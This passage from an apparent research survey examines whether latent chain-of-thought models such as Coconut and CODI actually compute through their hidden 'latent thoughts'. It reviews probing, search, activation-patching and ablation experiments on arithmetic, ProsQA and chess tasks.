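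A simple test would be to give the decoder the same latent thought but force it to begin with "0.4 × 120 =". The decoder is calculating the result if it continues with 48, and reading it from the latent thought if it still writes 36.

Even with a decoder that only reads, finding the step shows that the training worked, but the reasoner could still get its answer another way. Similarity scores have the same problem when training rewards similarity. The gain in accuracy suggests that the added content helps, which is some evidence that the reasoner uses it. But Wei and colleagues use selected examples, not a success rate over the test set, to support their claim that the decoded steps match the written ones.

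### How many latent thoughts the answer needs

Dilgren and Wiegreffe first asked whether there was any reasoning in the latent thoughts to read. They closed latent mode early, after anywhere from zero to five of the six latent thoughts, and made the model answer. They then found the smallest number after which the answer no longer changed. For the written reasoner, they removed whole steps instead. The table gives the average share of the full reasoning that each model needed for a stable answer:

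| Base model | Task | Written steps | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | GSM8K-Aug | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| GPT-2 Small | ProsQA | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K-Aug | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | ProsQA | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

On ProsQA, the hidden reasoners' answers were almost always fixed before the first latent thought. Their advantage over other models on this task must then come from something other than the latent thoughts. Training is the obvious candidate, since a model trained only on answers is not trained on the worked solutions. To test this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could each answer directly, in written steps or in latent thoughts, using the same data for all three. The GPT-2 version with Coconut scored 94.2% on ProsQA both directly and with latent thoughts. Separately trained models had scored 76.0% directly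 and 98.0% with latent thoughts.

The same control gave a less clear result on arithmetic. Latent thoughts added 5.9 percentage points over direct answers for CODI on GPT-2, but made almost no difference for Coconut (22.1% compared with 22.4%). However, Coconut had scored 33.1% when trained alone, so learning all three modes at once may have taught the model to answer without using its latent thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for written steps only on arithmetic, because the ordinary hidden reasoners did need some of their latent thoughts for it.

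### Searching for the reference solution

Their first method, a backtracking search, starts from a known solution and works backwards through the top ten tokens at each position. For the puzzle problem, it checks that 70 appears at the answer, then looks for 30 and 40 at earlier positions, then for 10 and 3 before the 30 and for 5 and 8 before the 40. The search succeeds only if it finds every number, with operands before their result. It ignores operators. Dilgren and Wiegreffe rarely found operators in latent thoughts, although Wei and colleagues report them in models that train successfully.

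The search covered 1,194 test problems. For Coconut on GPT-2, it found the dataset's own solution in 54% of correctly answered problems. Accepting any known alternative solution raised this to 65%, and letting the search take operands from the question raised it to 93%. Taking operands from the question made a much larger difference for the other three models, raising success from 8–17% to 65–71%. These models mostly keep intermediate results in their latent thoughts and leave the original numbers in the question, where attention can still reach them.

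The search might succeed by chance, because it has ten tokens per position to match against. To check this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five solutions to other problems with the same number of steps, and found at least one of the five only 2% to 8% of the time. This rules out the possibility that the lists contain almost any number. But this baseline is easy to beat, because another problem's solution usually involves different numbers. A harder baseline would use wrong calculations on the question's own numbers, such as adding Carmen's 10 minutes to her 8 sudokus.

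The search also found a correct solution in 24% to 36% of the problems that the models got wrong. One of these asks how much money Bailey started with if she receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100. Coconut's states contain both the 40 she received and the correct answer, 60. But 140 ranks above 60, and the model answers 140, apparently having added the 40 instead of subtracting it.

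Longer solutions were harder to find. For Coconut on GPT-2, the search found the solution for 99% of correct answers when it had two steps, but only 38% when it had five. For CODI, the rate fell from 85% to 20%. The search method itself caused some of the failures. In the melon problem, Coconut's states show 30% as 30, but the reference solution divides 30 by 100, so the search looked for a 100 that the states didn't contain.

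In another failure, Coconut does take a different route. Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The reference solution finds that Monic has 36, adds Bo's 40 to get 76, finds that Rani has 46, and adds that to 76 to get the total of 122. Coconut's hidden states show 36, 46 and 122, but not 76. It seems to add all three people's crabs at once, which is valid but takes one step fewer than any solution on the researchers' list.

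### Recovering a solution by changing the question

The backtracking search must be given a solution to look for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method, forward chaining, builds one from the latent thoughts. It treats the highest-ranked whole number at each position as the result of a step. It then lists the calculations that could produce this number from earlier results, numbers at a preceding position or numbers in the question, and tests these calculations by changing the question.

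In their example, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and the total number of medals awarded is 10 times what the two have together. One of CODI's states has 17 as its top number. This could be 22 − 5 or, by coincidence, 5 + 22 − 10. Changing the numbers in the question separates the two:

| Change to the question | 22 − 5 would become | 5 + 22 − 10 would become | Top number found |
|---|---|---|---|
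| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

After checking each step, the method works backwards from the answer and joins the steps whose results feed into later ones. In this example, it recovers 22 − 5 = 17, 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390, the same steps as the reference solution.

The method needs numbers that are single tokens and don't repeat, which left 460 test problems. For Coconut on GPT-2, it recovered a complete solution for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three checks, 84% if it had to pass two, and 67% if it had to pass all three. The 67% is the safest figure, because the coincidental calculation in the medal problem also passes one check. The method's success rate was up to 62 percentage points lower on wrong answers, and up to 49 points lower for Coconut on Llama than on GPT-2. CODI's results changed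 little with the base model.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that on arithmetic, Coconut and CODI mostly follow the expected steps in compressed form. Their study is the best evidence so far for that view, because it alters the questions to test whether a number changes as the proposed calculation predicts, which a single reading can't show. They add that the result may come from training. Both models learned from written solutions, so a model that developed hidden reasoning during pretraining, without such solutions to imitate, might be much harder to read.

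### The same patterns in models without feedback

If readable steps are evidence of hidden reasoning, they should be rarer in models that lack its supposed mechanism. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* tested this with two controls. One is the fixed-token model from the previous section, which goes through Coconut's training stages but never takes a hidden state back as an input. The other keeps the feedback but draws 30% of its training updates from a stage other than the current one. The paper also added latent positions to the original model and a written reasoner, neither of which had trained with them.

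They applied the logit lens at every latent position and counted how often it revealed an intermediate value from the reference solution:

| Model | GPT-2: value found | GPT-2: accuracy | Llama: value found | Llama: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4% | 1.4% | 30.7% | 7.7% |
| Written reasoner | 28.2% | 41.9% | 27.4% | 53.3% |
| Fixed tokens, no feedback | 62.1% | 26.4% | 58.2% | 26.8% |
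| Coconut | 45.4% | 35.7% | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 42.1% | 30.8% | 9.0% | 51.7% |
| CODI | 41.5% | 41.8% | 30.2% | 44.6% |

How often the lens finds a written value is a poor guide to how well a model reasons. On GPT-2, the control without feedback was the most readable model but the least accurate of those trained on the task. On Llama, the lens found as many intermediate values in the original model as in CODI, though the original model answered far fewer questions correctly. Coconut with mixed stages was the least readable Llama model but almost as accurate as the model that reasons in writing.

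CODI's apparent alternation between computing and storing values is also less general than it seemed. On GPT-2, the lens finds intermediate values about 70% to 75% of the time at every other position and almost never at the positions in between. Coconut and the written reasoner alternate more weakly on GPT-2, and CODI's alternation disappears on Llama.

The readable values may still be meaningful despite these controls. The model with fixed tokens was trained on the same written solutions and could compute subtotals in its layers and pass them on through attention. Its results mean that feeding hidden states back isn't what makes the steps readable. The count is also a cruder test than forward chaining, because it doesn't test whether a value changes correctly when the question changes. Neither team ran forward chaining on the fixed-token control. If that model passed as often as Coconut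 did, Dilgren and Wiegreffe's result would be stronger evidence about the effects of training on worked solutions than about latent thoughts.

### What happens when the latent thoughts are gone

The same study then removed the latent thoughts at test time. These are the results for GPT-2:

| Model | Arithmetic | Without latent thoughts | ProsQA | Without latent thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tokens, no feedback | 26.4% | 21.4% | 95.4% | 95.6% |
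| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 30.8% | 39.1% | 96.0% | 91.8% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Coconut clearly depends on its latent positions for arithmetic and hardly at all for ProsQA. But the drop to 7.7% overstates how much reasoning those positions contain. A GPT-2 trained to answer directly gets about 17% of the arithmetic questions right, so some of the loss must come from testing Coconut in a situation it wasn't trained for. On Llama, the fixed-token model also fell sharply, from 26.8% to 3.9%, even though its latent positions receive the same inputs on every question.

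The mixed-stage model probably improved from 30.8% to 39.1% because it kept training on the early stages, in which it writes out its steps, so it goes back to written reasoning when it has no latent thoughts. Its score is then close to the written reasoner's 41.9%. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* describes this behaviour after a similar change to Coconut's training. With fewer latent thoughts than usual, the revised model correctly wrote out the remaining steps, whereas the standard one tended to jump to an answer.

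The team behind the controls argues that asking whether a model "uses" its latent thoughts is too crude, because influence is a matter of degree. For each latent position, they found the directions in which small changes most affected the loss for the correct answer. For Coconut on GPT-2, there were about 127 such directions out of 768 on arithmetic and only 12 on ProsQA. Deleting them lowered accuracy on arithmetic, while deleting the same number of random directions did not. On ProsQA, deleting them made no difference, but greatly enlarging them changed Coconut's answers more often than enlarging random directions did.

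So a latent thought can change an answer that doesn't normally depend on it. But the ProsQA result is weak evidence about ordinary behaviour, because the team enlarged these components by up to 100 times, which they acknowledge can push a model outside its normal range. Patching experiments, which use states from real runs, give a better measure of influence.

### Does Coconut search many paths at once?

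The most ambitious claim based on reading latent thoughts is that Coconut explores several paths at once. Hao and colleagues made this claim after stopping Coconut partway through ProsQA questions and forcing it to continue in text. They calculated the probability of each category it might name next by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the name.

In one question, Alex belongs directly to four categories. After one latent thought, the model gave the highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus". After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which is on a different branch, reached through "grimpus". A reasoner that committed to the most promising category at each step would have stayed on the "lempus" branch. Across the test set, the leading candidates were closer in probability after the first latent thought than after the second. Hao and colleagues interpreted this as a breadth-first search,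 which checks every node one arrow away, then every node two arrows away, and gradually drops the bad branches.

These probabilities also have a simpler possible explanation: the model may be unsure which category to follow. A model that reasons in writing also spreads probability over the possible next categories just before it picks one. If Tom belongs to two categories, a model that is unsure which to follow and a model that is following both could both give each category a probability of 0.5. If the most probable category changes between two positions, that shows the model hadn't committed to one branch, but it doesn't show that the model worked out where both branches led.

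Hao and colleagues' own comparisons give another reason for doubt. On ProsQA, Coconut scored 97.0%, a version with fixed tokens scored 96.6%, and a version that went through the training stages without latent thoughts scored 95.5%. They inferred that computing capacity may not be what limits models on this task. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's early-stopping result is consistent with this, although they note that the model could still search while it reads the question or in latent thoughts it doesn't need.

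*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* repeated the reading on the whole test set for both Coconut and the fixed-token control. It looked at candidates one arrow from the start after one latent thought, two arrows after two, and so on. Coconut's top candidate was a correct one 65.1% of the time after one latent thought and 92.9% after four. For the fixed-token model, which has no feedback, the figures were 64.9% and 97.3%. The spread of probabilities narrowed in the same way in both models. In the mixed-stage model on GPT-2, which does have feedback, accuracy instead fell from 90.7% to 70.9%. The apparent search therefore depends on the training stages and doesn't require feedback.

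Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, tested whether three kinds of model hold several candidates in parallel. The simplest, Soft Thinking, needs no training. It feeds an existing language model an average of word embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities, instead of the embedding of one chosen word. In a 32-billion-parameter model, replacing this mixture with its most likely word hardly changed the hidden states (average cosine similarity 0.996), because most mixtures consisted almost entirely of one word.

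They then fine-tuned GPT-2 as a Coconut model on ProsQA. It scored 99.0% with six latent thoughts and 96.6% with none. The lens showed the final category ahead of all others from the start, and the intermediate categories on the path never took the lead. In a model that wrote out its steps, the correct next category led at first, and the final one took over only at the end. The Coconut model seems to find the answer while reading the question and then carry it through the latent thoughts.

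The result was different for small models that started from random weights, on a simplified version of ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 symbols:

| Accuracy | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With latent thoughts | 94.5% | 96.2% | 80.7% | 61.6% |
| Without latent thoughts | 13.8% | 16.0% | 62.8% | 63.0% |

The two- and four-layer models depended on their latent thoughts. In both, the correct next category had the highest probability at the intermediate steps, though in the two-layer model the wrong neighbours also had substantial probability. The eight-layer model depended on its latent thoughts much less and the twelve-layer model not at all, and neither showed this step-by-step progression. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that parallel reasoning appears only when a model is too small to find a shortcut and hasn't already learned from ordinary text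 to converge on one word in its last layers. To support the second condition, they fed equal mixtures of random words to a pretrained model and to a copy with random weights. The pretrained model's last layers converged on a few words, but the copy's did not.

This is the best evidence that a trained model can reason in something like the way the theory of superposition describes, but it isn't conclusive. These small models were trained with a different objective, which rewarded the state after $i$ latent thoughts for predicting the $i$-th node on the path, so seeing that node through the lens is unsurprising. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also define superposition as a state that encodes a distribution over several continuations, which would include ordinary uncertainty about the next word. A stricter test would change the arrows beyond one of the wrong neighbours and check whether the next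 latent thought changes to match. It should change if the model is searching both branches, but need not if the model is only uncertain which to take.

Most studies examine pretrained Coconut models, and the evidence that these models search in parallel on ProsQA is now weak. They hardly depend on their latent thoughts for this task, and a model without feedback gives the same readings.

### Presence, order and use

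A readable value that changes correctly with the question is good evidence that the value is present. But failing to read subtotals from the mixed-stage Llama model doesn't show that they are absent, because the model could have stored them in a form that the lens can't read.

The backtracking search only partly tests whether the values come in the written order. It requires operands to come before their results, so in the employee problem it would accept 60 before 180. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* used a much stricter test, counting how often each position revealed the written step with the same number. For CODI on GPT-2, this was 63.9% at the first position, 15.3% at the third and 3.2% at the fifth. Some of this decline is unavoidable, since most solutions have two to four steps and CODI's values appear at every other position. These figures are evidence against a fixed schedule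 of one latent thought per written step, but the values could still come in a sensible order.

A decoder can also read out a value that the model doesn't use. Wei and colleagues mention that after SIM-CoT reaches the right answer, its remaining latent thoughts repeat it, and they left these repeats out of their charts. A decoder finds the answer in each repeat, though the model may need only one copy.

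Forward chaining can't detect idle values either, because it changes the question and not the latent thought. In the system that computes 16 without using it, changing the recruitment problem from 3 founders to 4 changes the 16 to 18 and the answer to 27. The same happens in a system that uses the value. To tell the two systems apart, researchers have to change the 16 itself and keep the question the same.

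## Whether the hidden steps produce the answer

Changing an intermediate value while keeping the question the same is easiest when the value is in text, because anyone can edit a sentence. Researchers therefore developed tests based on such changes for written reasoning before adapting them to vectors.

### Editing written reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They let the model write out its reasoning, changed the text, and then asked for an answer.

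In one test, researchers cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence and looked at the answer it gave. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after five, the last four probably made no difference. In another test, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model write the rest. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four, so 7.2% of the population owned at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, the model went on to calculate 6% and chose 4.67%, since 6% was not among the options. They also reworded the reasoning, in case the phrasing carried information that a reader couldn't see, and replaced it with rows of dots to check whether extra tokens helped by themselves.

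Rewording hardly changed accuracy, and the dots gave no improvement over answering directly. The effect of cutting the text depended on the task. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The accuracy gained by writing out the steps did not reliably predict how much the answers depended on the text. On logic questions from a civil service exam, the gain was only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the text more than they did in any other task except algebra.

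On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model more often changed its answer after reasoning than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suspect that the larger model could often answer without the reasoning steps. These models are old, but the same explanation could apply to a hidden reasoner that can work out the answer while it reads the question.

### The same tests on vectors

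Each change to the text has a rough equivalent for latent thoughts:

| Change to written steps | Change to latent thoughts |
|---|---|
| Cut the text short | Delete latent thoughts, or leave latent mode early |
| Replace the text with dots | Replace them with zeros, random noise or an average vector |
| Insert a mistake | Replace one with a latent thought from a problem with a different intermediate value |
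| Reword the text | Replace one with a latent thought from a problem with the same intermediate value |

The last two are forms of activation patching, which means replacing a hidden state with one from another run and observing what changes.

Dots are ordinary text, but a vector of zeros is unlike any input used in training. Replacing a vector with zeros can therefore disrupt the computation regardless of what the original vector represented. Attention scores determine how much a position draws on each earlier position. In the first layer of a network without bias terms, a zero vector gives them all the same score, so the position receives a blend of the whole prompt instead of the relevant part.

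Researchers usually rescale random noise to the length of a real latent thought. The noise still points in an arbitrary direction, which in 768 dimensions is almost certainly nearly at right angles to any particular direction the model uses. An average of latent thoughts over many problems is closer to the model's usual inputs, but it still carries information. If latent thoughts store subtotals of 60, 120 and 180 along one direction, their average stores 120, so using the average can give the model a wrong subtotal instead of removing the subtotal.

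The choice of what to replace latent thoughts with can reverse the conclusion. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, replaced all the latent thoughts of a CODI model based on Llama-3.2-1B as it answered ProsQA questions. Replacing them with zeros changed 36.9% of its answers, while noise changed 1.4% and the average for each position changed 0.4%. If they had tried only zeros, they could have concluded that the model relied heavily on what its latent thoughts contained.

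### Backup routes

A model may also use a latent thought and still manage without it. Suppose that in the recruitment problem, a model takes the 16 new recruits from a latent thought when it can, and otherwise recalculates 8 × 2 from the question. A different model ignores the 16 but breaks down when it receives an unfamiliar vector:

| Test | Uses the 16, but can recalculate it | Ignores the 16, but fails on unfamiliar vectors |
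|---|---|---|
| Replace the latent thought with zeros | 24 | Wrong answer |
| Replace it with one that stores 20 | 28 | 24 |

Zeroing the vector would lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about both models, because it only tests whether a model needs a normal vector in that position. The swap tests whether the answer changes to match the value stored there.

Researchers can also ask whether a step is sufficient by itself. The team behind *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), a study of written reasoning, tested necessity and sufficiency separately. They first removed a set of features from a hidden state and found that the answer became less probable. Then they set the whole state to zero, restored only those features, and calculated

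$$\text{recovery} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{zero}}}{p_{\text{normal}} - p_{\text{zero}}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability of the model's answer. Recovery averaged 1.05, so those features alone made the answer slightly more probable than the full state did. This shows that the features are enough to rescue the model from a zeroed state, but not that the model normally relies on them alone.

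Even a swap can miss a value that the model uses. The answer stays at 24 if the recalculated 16 supports it more strongly than the swapped latent thought supports 28, so researchers should also record whether the probability of 28 has risen. Copies of a value cause a similar problem. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, restoring one latent thought at a time recovered nothing, but restoring all together recovered the original behaviour well.

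### Swapping one subtotal for another

Researchers have run such swaps on a CODI model based on Llama-3.2-1B, after checking whether its latent thoughts helped. Like Dilgren and Wiegreffe, they trained one network to answer directly, after written steps, or after latent thoughts, so that all three modes benefited from the same worked solutions.

| Test | Direct | Written steps | Latent thoughts |
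|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.7% | 42.1% | 41.6% |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 67.8% | 80.4% | 83.3% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 45.8% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 67.2% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

Latent thoughts helped about as much as written steps on arithmetic and not at all on commonsense questions.

The team then wrote 20 templates for three-step problems, including the recruitment problem, and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10. The logit lens showed the first subtotal, 8, at the third latent thought and the second, 16, at the fifth. Both subtotals tended to appear even when the model's answer was wrong. The final answer didn't appear, which fits CODI's training on worked solutions that leave out the last step.

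To test whether the model used these values, the team replaced one latent thought at a time with an average taken from other problems. Accuracy didn't change when those problems had the same subtotals as the original. When the subtotals differed, accuracy fell noticeably, but only at the third and fifth latent thoughts. The model therefore needs the right subtotals but not the exact vectors.

This comparison can't show whether the swapped vector supplies the subtotals or the answer, because in the recruitment problem the subtotals 8 and 16 always go with the answer 24. To help separate the two, the researchers replaced only the fifth latent thought, using an average vector for a chosen second subtotal. If that subtotal is 20 and the model adds it to the first, it should answer 8 + 20 = 28. A team of 10 whose members each recruit 2 people also gains 20 recruits, but its total is 30, so copying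 that problem's answer would not give 28.

The model gave the predicted answer much more often after these swaps than after a swap with a random vector. This worked even with vectors from other templates. The rate was still not very high, and the team points out that the question still supported the original answer. They had also found signs that the model could partly work out the subtotals and the answer from the question alone, which would give it another way to reach the answer.

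To weaken that route, they removed the numbers from the model's representation of the question by averaging the hidden states for each template over 50 versions with different numbers. This kept the structure of the problem, but the model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring its original latent thoughts raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% in normal use. Latent thoughts averaged from other problems with the same subtotals did just as well, but those from problems with different subtotals didn't help.

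So the subtotals were sometimes enough for a correct answer, but the model normally gets more information from the question. Part of the shortfall may come from the test. The last step of the recruitment problem needs only 8 and 16, but if a template's last step needs another number from the question, even perfect subtotals would not be enough.

This is the clearest evidence that a hidden reasoner uses the values a written solution would contain, because the answer changed in the predicted direction. But it comes from one small model and simple templates, and CODI behaves differently on longer chains.

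### Longer chains of steps

Liang and Pan, in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer CODI model on chains of the form

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

where "mod 50" means keeping the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 7, 9 and 4, the first step gives 7 × 9 + 1 = 64, which becomes 14. The second gives 14 × 4 + 1 = 57, which becomes 7.

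For these two-step problems, they took pairs with the same last input but different intermediate values and moved a hidden state from one problem to the other. When they did this at the first latent thought, the model gave the answer to the problem the state came from 80.1% of the time. The rate was 71.5% at the second latent thought, 0.5% at the fifth and zero at the sixth.

A latent thought that stored the finished answer would have the same effect, but another experiment makes this unlikely. When Liang and Pan changed only the last input and then restored the original latent thoughts, the original answer never came back, so the latent thoughts were evidently not supplying it. The model seems to combine the intermediate value with the last input only when it is about to answer.

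The intermediate value was readable at all six latent thoughts, including the last two, where swapping it had almost no effect. To find out where the model got the value from, the team blocked the answer position from attending to any latent thought or to the markers around them. Accuracy on problems the model had previously solved fell to 3.8%. They then unblocked one latent thought at a time:

| Only latent thought available | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
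|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87% | 97% | 94% | 80% | 47% | 28% |

Any of the first four latent thoughts is nearly enough by itself, so removing just one would make the value look unimportant. The fifth matters only when the earlier copies are unavailable. Swapping an early latent thought is more effective because it also changes the later ones, which the model computes from it. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* maps such influences between steps, and the next section explains this approach.

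In three-step problems, both intermediate values usually appeared, although not in every training run. With four or more steps, the model rarely kept the whole series of intermediate values, and only the last one or two were readable. This was still true at 31 steps, and giving the model as many as 20 latent thoughts didn't reliably produce a longer series.

Dropping the early values can be legitimate here. If the current value is $s$ and the next two inputs are 10 and 5, the chain gives

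$$5(10s + 1) + 1 = 50s + 6 \equiv 6 \pmod{50}$$

The result is 6 whatever $s$ was, so a model can ignore everything before those two steps. In general, an input that shares a factor $d$ with 50 merges the possible values in groups of $d$, and 29 of the 49 possible inputs do this. With a prime modulus such as 41, no input does, so every earlier value still matters.

Liang and Pan compared CODI with models that answer directly or write every step, on problems with up to 32 inputs:

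| Modulus | Direct | CODI | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 5.4% | 8.7% | 100% |
| 48 | 45.6% | 91.1% | 100% |
| 49 | 8.5% | 20.0% | 100% |
| 50 | 25.8% | 44.0% | 100% |

CODI does best with modulus 48, which shares factors with many inputs. With modulus 41, which is prime, it mostly fails, and even the last intermediate value is no longer readable. Prime moduli can also be hard for a model that writes out its reasoning, which got only 28.7% with modulus 43. But with modulus 50, that model got every problem right while CODI got 44.0%, which suggests that CODI also drops early values it needs.

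The same pattern appeared when Liang and Pan replaced the arithmetic with lookup tables. On five-step problems, the model kept the full series when every table gave some inputs the same output, only late values when some tables did, and no clear series when none did. The number of steps at which the model stops using the written route therefore depends on the task.

Learning to imitate written solutions seems to put these values into the latent thoughts. The late values remained when the team removed CODI's loss for matching hidden states, but disappeared when the team also stopped training the model to write the steps.

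### Losing the route during training

ProsQA allows a different test, because changing one link in the graph can change the right answer. In the example about Tom, who is a terpus and therefore a brimpus, we can change "every brimpus is a lempus" to "every brimpus is a scrompus". The answer then changes from lempus to scrompus. Jin and colleagues found such an edit for 405 of the 500 test questions and measured

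$$\text{responsiveness} = P(\text{correct on edited question} \mid \text{correct on original question})$$

A GPT-2 that writes its steps scored 72.5%, Coconut 16.6%, CODI 3.8% and a model that answers directly 0.3%. Coconut was nevertheless the most accurate on the original questions. Because the team had saved the model after each epoch (one pass through the training data), they could see when it stopped following the edits:

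| Epoch | Steps replaced by latent thoughts | Accuracy on original questions | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 53.8% | 79% |
| 10 | 1 | 67.9% | 72% |
| 15 | 2 | 79.5% | 68% |
| 16 | 3 | 83.7% | 38% |
| 20 | 3 | 90.6% | 28% |
| 48 | 6 | 96.5% | 17% |

The model's responsiveness to the edits fell most sharply when the third step disappeared from the text. Two further training runs showed the same drop. It was largest for questions that need exactly three steps, whose reasoning had just become fully hidden. When the team kept the model at two latent thoughts for six extra epochs, responsiveness held steady, then fell as soon as they introduced the third. CODI, which uses six latent thoughts from the beginning, hardly responded to the edits at any point.

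By the end, Coconut usually kept its original answer even when an edit changed the correct one, so it must have relied on cues that the edit left in place. On 345 of the questions, it got only 20.9% right after such an edit, far below the 50% expected if the edits had left it guessing. It got 96.8% right when an edit didn't change the answer, but a model that ignored the edit would also do well on those.

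The latent thoughts also lost influence. Replacing them all with noise changed 13.9% of answers at epoch 6 and none at epoch 48. This agrees with *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), which concludes from steering experiments and tests with misleading cues that Coconut's latent thoughts act mainly as placeholders.

Jin and colleagues also exchanged latent thoughts between each original question and its edited version. Whether they exchanged the first two or all of them, only two of 2,430 answers changed. They point out that the model could still recover the information from the question, but the experiment can't establish that it has this backup route. In 335 of the 405 pairs, the edit affects only the last link in the path, so even a perfect step-by-step reasoner could have the same first two latent thoughts for both versions. At the end of training, noise had no effect either, so the model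 may not have been using its latent thoughts in the first place.

Arithmetic gave a different result when the model had to produce a number. Jin and colleagues trained separate Coconut models on GSM8K questions with open answers and with two options:

| Answers changed | Open: early in training | Open: final | Two options: early | Two options: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 64.1% | 87.4% | 31.6% | 10.1% |
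| Another question's latent thoughts | 88.7% | 93.2% | 33.3% | 11.3% |

The formats aren't directly comparable, because a random guess between two options leaves the answer unchanged half the time. The figures for open answers also include changes from one wrong number to another. Still, the opposite trends suggest that models can more easily do without the hidden steps when they choose between two answers. The 93.2% is far higher than the 2.5% that Chang and colleagues found for a similar transplant. Their models were much larger and may have been better at solving the problems directly.

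The team then tried to preserve responsiveness on ProsQA. In one version, they trained each latent thought to predict the first token of the category that the missing written step would have reached. In another, they gave 30% of the training examples in an earlier format that kept at least one step in text. They tested each model with its reasoning fully hidden, and again with two latent thoughts followed by written steps:

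| Training | Fully hidden: accuracy | Fully hidden: responsiveness | Partly written: accuracy | Partly written: responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Coconut | 89.6% | 10.1% | 89.5% | 10.1% |
| Supervised latent thoughts | 95.6% | 29.6% | 84.6% | 27.4% |
| Earlier formats mixed in | 91.7% | 9.3% | 83.6% | 53.2% |
| Both | 95.8% | 28.2% | 88.0% | 55.5% |

Supervision roughly tripled the model's responsiveness to edits when the reasoning was hidden, but the model still failed to follow about 70% of them. Mixing in earlier formats helped only when the model could write some of its steps. A model that follows an edit may have worked out the new answer while reading the question, so better responsiveness doesn't show that the latent thoughts produced the answer.

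### Chess: the weights or the scratchpad

Training on latent thoughts could also improve a hidden reasoner by changing its weights, even if the model makes little use of those thoughts afterwards. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) argues for this explanation in a study of chess. Kshirsagar trained the language model Qwen3-14B to analyse a position in five written sections and then choose a move, then replaced the first two sections with four latent thoughts, as in Coconut. When two more latent thoughts replaced the third section, the share of legal moves fell to 19%, so Kshirsagar went back to the version with four.

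Reinforcement learning that rewarded legal and strong moves then raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61%. False claims of checkmate fell from 19 in 100 positions to none. But the model didn't become a better player. It matched the first choice of the chess engine Stockfish about 10% of the time throughout, roughly the rate Kshirsagar estimates for random legal moves.

Kshirsagar compared the model's own latent thoughts with five alternatives, before and after reinforcement learning, and later repeated the final model's tests on 1,000 positions. The table gives the share of legal moves:

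| Content of the four positions | Before (100 positions) | After (100 positions) | After (1,000 positions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own latent thoughts | 48% | 58% | 56.7% |
| One fixed average | 48% | 58% | 56.5% |
| Random noise | 48% | 60% | 55.5% |
| None; positions removed | 44% | 57% | 54.7% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% | 46.1% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% | 11.3% |

The 58% differs from the 61% above because of small numerical variations between runs of the same model.

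The fixed average worked as well as the real latent thoughts, while zeros made performance collapse, though neither contains anything about the current board. Padding tokens did more harm than removing the positions, probably because the model had learned to ignore padding and now had to attend to it. The failures with zeros and padding show how the model handles unfamiliar inputs, not what its latent thoughts meant.

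Latent thoughts at the same position also had an average cosine similarity of 0.992 across different boards. This alone is weak evidence that they ignore the board, because two vectors of equal length with that similarity still differ by about an eighth of their length, which could be enough to store something useful. Replacing the thoughts with a fixed average gives better evidence, because it removes those differences without lowering the share of legal moves.

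The case for the weights is weaker. After its latent thoughts, the model still writes three of the five sections, where it can examine the board again, so it has an unusually good chance to reach the answer without them. Kshirsagar trained a version that wrote all five sections, and it reached 52% legal moves after reinforcement learning. But that version trained for 500 steps instead of 150, with a higher learning rate, so latent thoughts may not explain the difference between 52% and 61%. A model trained with fixed tokens in the same four positions would be a better control.

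Kshirsagar also concludes that reinforcement learning made the model more robust. With zeros, the model kept 16% of its normal share of legal moves after reinforcement learning, up from 2% before. But its absolute loss was slightly larger, at 49 legal moves per 100 positions after and 47 before. Each version comes from a single training run.

Another team drew the opposite conclusion from similar results. Kshirsagar describes the team's tests on Switch, a hidden reasoner for mathematics, which used problems the model had solved with latent steps. Replacing those steps with zeros cut accuracy from 100% to 33.3%, skipping them cut it by 19 percentage points, and replacing them with random vectors cut it by 9.5 points. The team took this as evidence that the latent steps perform necessary computation.

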